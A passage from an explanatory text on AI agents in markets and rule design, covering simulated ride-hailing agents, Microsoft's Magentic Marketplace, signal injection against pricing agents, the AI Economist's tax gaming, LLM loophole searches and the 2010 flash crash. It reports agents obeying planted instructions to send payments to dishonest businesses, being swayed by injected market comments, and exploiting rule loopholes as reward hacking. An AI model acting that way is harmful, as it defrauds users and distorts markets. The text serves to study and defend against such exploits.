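Wang and Fielbaum also mixed drivers who had agents with drivers who followed every instruction. The next table compares both groups' daily incomes, once the agents knew the rules, with drivers' incomes in a city where everyone followed every instruction.

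| Drivers with agents | Policy | Change for each driver with an agent | Change for each other driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 500 | Reactive | +$7.10 | −$2.70 |
| 100 of 500 | Anticipatory | +$90.40 | +$2.70 |
| 250 of 500 | Reactive | +$5.90 | −$6.50 |
| 250 of 500 | Anticipatory | +$72.90 | +$2.20 |

With 100 agents and the reactive policy, drivers with agents gained about $700 a day in total and drivers without them lost about $1,100. The reactive policy already sends drivers to most places with unserved passengers, so the agents mainly took fares from other drivers. The anticipatory policy makes fewer offers and leaves more passengers waiting. Agents that left quiet districts on their own initiative picked up these passengers. Each unpaid move added roughly one trip to the city's total, compared with about a fifth of a trip under the reactive policy.

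The comparison exaggerates the value of an agent, because the obedient drivers never move unless the platform pays them. Under the anticipatory policy, they spend long periods waiting in quiet districts that many real drivers would leave. The anticipatory policy is also not necessarily better for drivers. When every driver had an agent and knew the rules, they earned 2.6% less under it than under the reactive policy.

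The simulation also leaves out the best-known way drivers have exploited a platform's rules, which is logging off together to create a shortage and push up fares. The simulated drivers could not log off or contact one another, so their good behaviour does not rule out this kind of coordination among real drivers if a platform publishes its rules.

### The first offer wins

Agents can also be easy to exploit. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with language model agents on both sides. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating, question several, and pay for one of their offers. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers.

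In the Microsoft study, the agents strongly tended to take the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models, so the advantage came from replying first. A restaurant whose customers use such agents gains more from answering sooner than from lowering its prices, which creates a race for speed like the one on stock exchanges. A platform could hold the offers for a few seconds and deliver them together, as in a batch auction, although the study did not test this.

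When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, whereas Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search exhaustively. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it found but didn't get better results.

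Some businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* put fake awards, invented reviews or instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models were far more vulnerable, and planted instructions often got them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but some customers will still be using older models.

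### When a sentence changes the value

An agent that ignores planted instructions can still be swayed by a remark. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated a market like that of Calvano and colleagues and let one firm alter the market information that reached a rival's pricing agent. The firm could write a price as "147 cents" instead of "1.47", list the competitors in a different order, or add a comment about weakening demand. None of these edits changed the market itself or told the agent what to charge.

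The comments had the largest effects. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, a comment about stagnation lowered the firms' average score from −0.15 to −3.84 when the agents used Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model. At that level, the firms lose money on their sales. Larger models were not consistently less affected. The same comment moved the score by 0.72 with the smallest of four Qwen models, 1.39 with the next smallest and 0.35 with the largest.

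The score averages all the firms' profits, so it measures damage to the market but not whether the attacker gained. An attacker that starts a price war also has to compete in it. Lee and Park blocked the comments by deleting any line labelled "Market signal" before the agent read it. This filter works only if the attacker keeps using the label, and in a real market it could also delete true news about demand.

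This sensitivity undermines the assumption behind strategy-proof mechanisms that each participant's value is fixed before the auction begins. In the second-price auction for a painting worth $90 to Ana and $60 to Ben, Ben could get Ana's agent to read that the artist is going out of fashion. If the agent's valuation drops to $50, Ben wins and pays $50. He gains $10 by changing that valuation, even though the auction still gives him no reason to lie about his own.

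The problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose a painting is worth $90 to Ana, but her agent values it at $80 or $100 depending on how she words her request. An agent that bids truthfully in a second-price auction could then bid either amount. If the highest rival bid is $95, a bid of $100 wins and Ana pays $95, which is $5 more than the painting is worth to her.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), concludes that standard truthful auctions, such as the VCG auction, fail for language model agents whose values depend on the prompt. It proposes obviously strategy-proof rules, such as the ascending clock. A clock should prevent mistakes that come from misunderstanding the auction, but an agent that has the wrong value will still leave at the wrong price. Ana can avoid that by giving her agent a $90 limit in advance. Setting a limit is harder when she is buying a house,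 because the agent has to work out what each house is worth to her.

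## Testing and repairing rules before and after agents join

Most rules, unlike those of an ascending clock auction, have no proof of the best way to play under them. A designer can still find some of their flaws by letting agents try to exploit a draft before anyone depends on it.

To test the club's sign-up sheet, the designer gives the draft rules to some agents, specifies what each gains from each outcome, and trains or prompts them to gain as much as they can. If an agent scores one point for a place its owner uses and two for a place it sells, the agents soon learn to book places and sell them by changing the names on the bookings. The designer bans name changes and runs the test again. Now the agents cancel a booking and instantly rebook it for the buyer, as the visa resellers did, so the designer puts cancelled places into a lottery and tests that rule.

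If the designer had given points only for places that their owners used, agents would have had no reason to learn to resell places. Agents in a test can find a strategy only if the simulation allows the actions it requires and the payoffs reward it.

### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used agents this way to design an income tax. Four or ten simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. At the start of each of ten tax years, a program called the planner set the rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. The workers learned by trial and error to earn money without working too much. The planner learned the same way to raise a chosen measure of welfare, such as productivity multiplied by equality.

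Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because every change in the taxes changes what is worth doing. Workers that met high, erratic taxes early on could learn that work is never worthwhile and stop trying. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for working and then the taxes, and let the workers practise under random tax rates before the planner began learning to set better ones.

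High earners learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their tax. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 50,000 a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 50,000 in each of two years pays 20,000 a year, or 40,000 in all. One who earns 100,000 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 20,000 + 5,000 = 25,000. Both earn the same total. The simulation did not allow workers to hide income.

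Alternating can save tax only if the rate falls somewhere as income rises. Under a flat tax, timing makes no difference. If the rate only rises, alternating costs more. With a rate of 10% on the first 50,000 and 40% above that, a worker who earns 50,000 each year pays 10,000 over two years, while one who earns 100,000 one year and nothing the next pays 25,000.

The planner's schedule did have such a fall, with its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates between 160 and 510. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports the same trick under a schedule from economic theory whose rates mostly fell as income rose. Zheng and colleagues did not see it under rates modelled on the American federal income tax, which only rise with income.

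Taxing average income over the two years would remove the gain, since both workers average 50,000 and would owe 40,000. The planner could only set rates, so it looked for the ones that gave the best results while workers gamed them. The trick was also easier in the simulation than it would be for people. The simulation counts effort the same whenever a worker exerts it, so doing two years' work in one brings no extra fatigue.

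### Did the learned tax hold up?

In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the planner's schedule matched a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In the full economy with four workers, the planner's schedule scored 8% higher than the formula on one measure of welfare and 12% higher on another. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The formula assumes that workers' choices don't affect one another. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the workers who sold them.

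The 2020 version also tested a learned tax schedule on paid online participants. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on productivity multiplied by equality, and better than American tax rates or no tax. But the participants could not trade, and some blocked others' access to resources or trapped them in corners of the map.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, got a less favourable result for a learned planner. A language model played both the planner and 100 workers, whose invented biographies were based on census data. The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with American tax rates, while a schedule in the style of Saez raised it by 114%. The paper's abstract says the planner improves on Saez, but both of its direct comparisons favour Saez. The Saez schedules, however, built on the planner's solution. The workers chose only their hours, and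 the model assumes that each settles into a fixed response, so it is poorly suited to revealing tricks such as alternating incomes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers responding only in the ways the simulation allows. In Zheng and colleagues' own results, the Saez tax always beat American rates on one welfare measure and often lost to them on the other. The limit on workers' responses is more serious for anyone looking for loopholes. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) calls such simulations naive because they exclude clever non-compliance.

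### Searching the law for loopholes

Fratrič and colleagues instead translated a selection of real tax laws into code. A program then searched for profitable ways to set up subsidiaries, transfer a patent and license it between them. The plans they compared all did the same business in the same four countries, so neutral laws should have left every plan with roughly the same profit. But profits fell in sharp steps, and the most profitable plans relied on two provisions of Dutch law that form part of the "Dutch sandwich", a notorious way of moving profits to places such as Bermuda.

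This method can expose a loophole without anyone describing it in advance, because it looks for equivalent businesses that pay different amounts of tax. But people had to choose and translate the laws, and they chose laws already known to allow this scheme.

Language models can read the law without a translation, but they produce some schemes that don't work. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, took 36 known American tax schemes and changed one step in each so that the scheme would fail. Three leading models of the time still judged between 12 and 20 of them viable. None of the models tested could consistently write a workable scheme, although an older model, o1-preview, produced a scheme that appears to be new. Today's models should do better, but somebody still has to check their proposals. Each of the 36 schemes took an expert at least nine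 hours to construct and verify, and many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested and repaired 72 simulated rule systems. They made 32 of these from real regulations by removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. One language model, which was not told to look for loopholes, read the rules and wrote plans to score well under them. A second model worked out what each plan would achieve, and the first trained on the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, their system added a rule against it and continued.

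The search rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments. For airline tickets, one plan covered nine of the ten amendments. The traveller books a cheaper flight that connects in the city they want to reach, skips the last leg, and brings only hand luggage because the airline sends checked bags to the final stop.

These loopholes are public, so the model had probably read about some of them. In the other 40 systems, which had invented rules and planted loopholes, the search found about 52%. An untrained model that wrote a large batch of plans at once found 54% of the real loopholes and 61% of those in the 20 systems set in fictional worlds. A designer can therefore find many of the loopholes in a draft before paying to train an attacker.

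### Patches that are too narrow

Many of the added rules banned the wording of a plan without removing the reason for it. When Liu and colleagues extended the search from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems, the search kept finding loopholes to the end. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, later plans used the same trick with small changes to satisfy the new rules. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on how many loopholes the search found.

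In the tax example, if the government banned years without income, the worker could still earn 1,000 in one year and 99,000 in the other and pay 25,300 instead of 40,000. If it taxed the average income of the two years instead, the worker would gain nothing by splitting income unevenly.

The designer also has to inspect the attacking model's plans, because the model often fails to recognize its own exploits. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review its plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

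Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a cycle in which one agent drafts the rules, a second looks for loopholes in them, and a third uses the results of simulated attacks to suggest changes. The system keeps every successful attack and reruns it against each new draft to check that closing one loophole hasn't reopened another. The researchers have not yet published results for this cycle. Even a draft that withstands every saved attack may contain a loophole that no agent has found.

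### Who can change a rule, and how fast

Once a scheme is running, how quickly its rules can be repaired depends on who controls them. Polymarket switched its five-minute Bitcoin contracts to average prices 15 days after announcing the change. American futures exchanges can also amend their own contracts, but they review the change against principles set by law and publish a notice. A filing by CME Group, which runs several such exchanges, is one example.

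Legislation can take decades. Liu and colleagues compared their search on drug patents with the history of American law and found that the search reached three problems in the same order. First, drug companies could repeatedly block a cheaper copy for 30 months at a time, until Congress limited them to one such delay per application in 2003. Second, companies paid rivals to postpone their copies, which the Supreme Court held in 2013 could break antitrust law. Third, companies moved patients to a slightly altered drug to avoid competition from copies of the old one. Bills against this "product hopping" had still not passed in 2026.

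Changing rules too quickly also causes trouble. In the simulation by Karten and colleagues, workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax. A planner that changed the rates every 8 steps reached 62% of the best possible welfare, compared with 90% for one that waited 128 steps. The faster planner judged each tax by the behaviour of workers who were still adapting to it.

### The flash crash and the five-second pause

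A halt can limit the damage before anyone knows what needs repair. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program was selling E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

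Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no additional investor wants to buy. Under its rule, heavy trading counted as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That is reasonable when most buyers intend to keep what they buy, but these traders were reselling to one another within moments.

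At 2:45:28 p.m., CME Group's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Afterwards the selling pressure eased, more buyers came forward and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause did not work by stopping that program. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which describes a similar safeguard, says that customers can enter, change and cancel orders during a pause, which helps the market return to a proper price. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but one crash cannot prove that it did.

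A sharp price movement was enough to trigger the pause, without a diagnosis of its cause. Regulators released their full findings on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

A five-second trading pause is 25,000 times as long as the 200 microseconds within which most races on the London exchange take place, but it barely gives a person time to read a screen. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short when major news moves prices. Five seconds may also be enough for an AI agent to place new orders. People can take back decisions only if a halt lasts long enough for them to understand what happened and their firms let them overrule the programs.

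A trading pause on one exchange can worsen a price fall on others. In one crash, American shares lost $862 billion within 20 minutes, as ForexLive (2010) reported from Bloomberg data. Of the exchanges that trade American shares, only the New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading when prices moved sharply. Regulators suspected that this mismatch had deepened the fall, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses across the markets for shares and related futures.

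### Choosing a repair

Besides slowing the process, a designer can remove a program's advantage, charge for it or restrict who may enter.

| Human limit that programs lack | Type of repair | Example | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Remove the advantage | Batch auctions | Traders have to wait |
| Reaction time | Charge for it | Timeboost | One reseller can end up with most of the access |
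| Reaction time | Slow the process | Trading halts | Prices can fall further on exchanges that stay open |
| Attention | Charge for it | Trading fees | Small pricing errors last longer |
| Effort | Charge for it | Deposits | People without spare money stay out |
| Effort | Restrict entry | Caps on open bug reports | Some good reports can't get in |
| Search for strategies | Remove the advantage | Closing loopholes that test agents find | Rules grow longer, and agents look for what the test missed |
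| Needing to talk to collude | Charge for it | Penalties for high prices | A wrong estimate of the competitive price punishes honest firms |
| One identity per person | Restrict entry | Personhood credentials | People without one lose access, and others lend theirs |

A rule's side effects can be as large as its benefits. In a simulated network of 100 agents, Zhang and colleagues studied attackers that earned a good reputation in one kind of work and then cheated in another. The attacks succeeded 33% of the time when cheaters did not lose a deposit and 3% when they did. But the system wrongly flagged 55% of honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say that real use would require a better threshold, a way to appeal and human oversight of serious penalties. Without these safeguards, honest participants would have good reason not to join.
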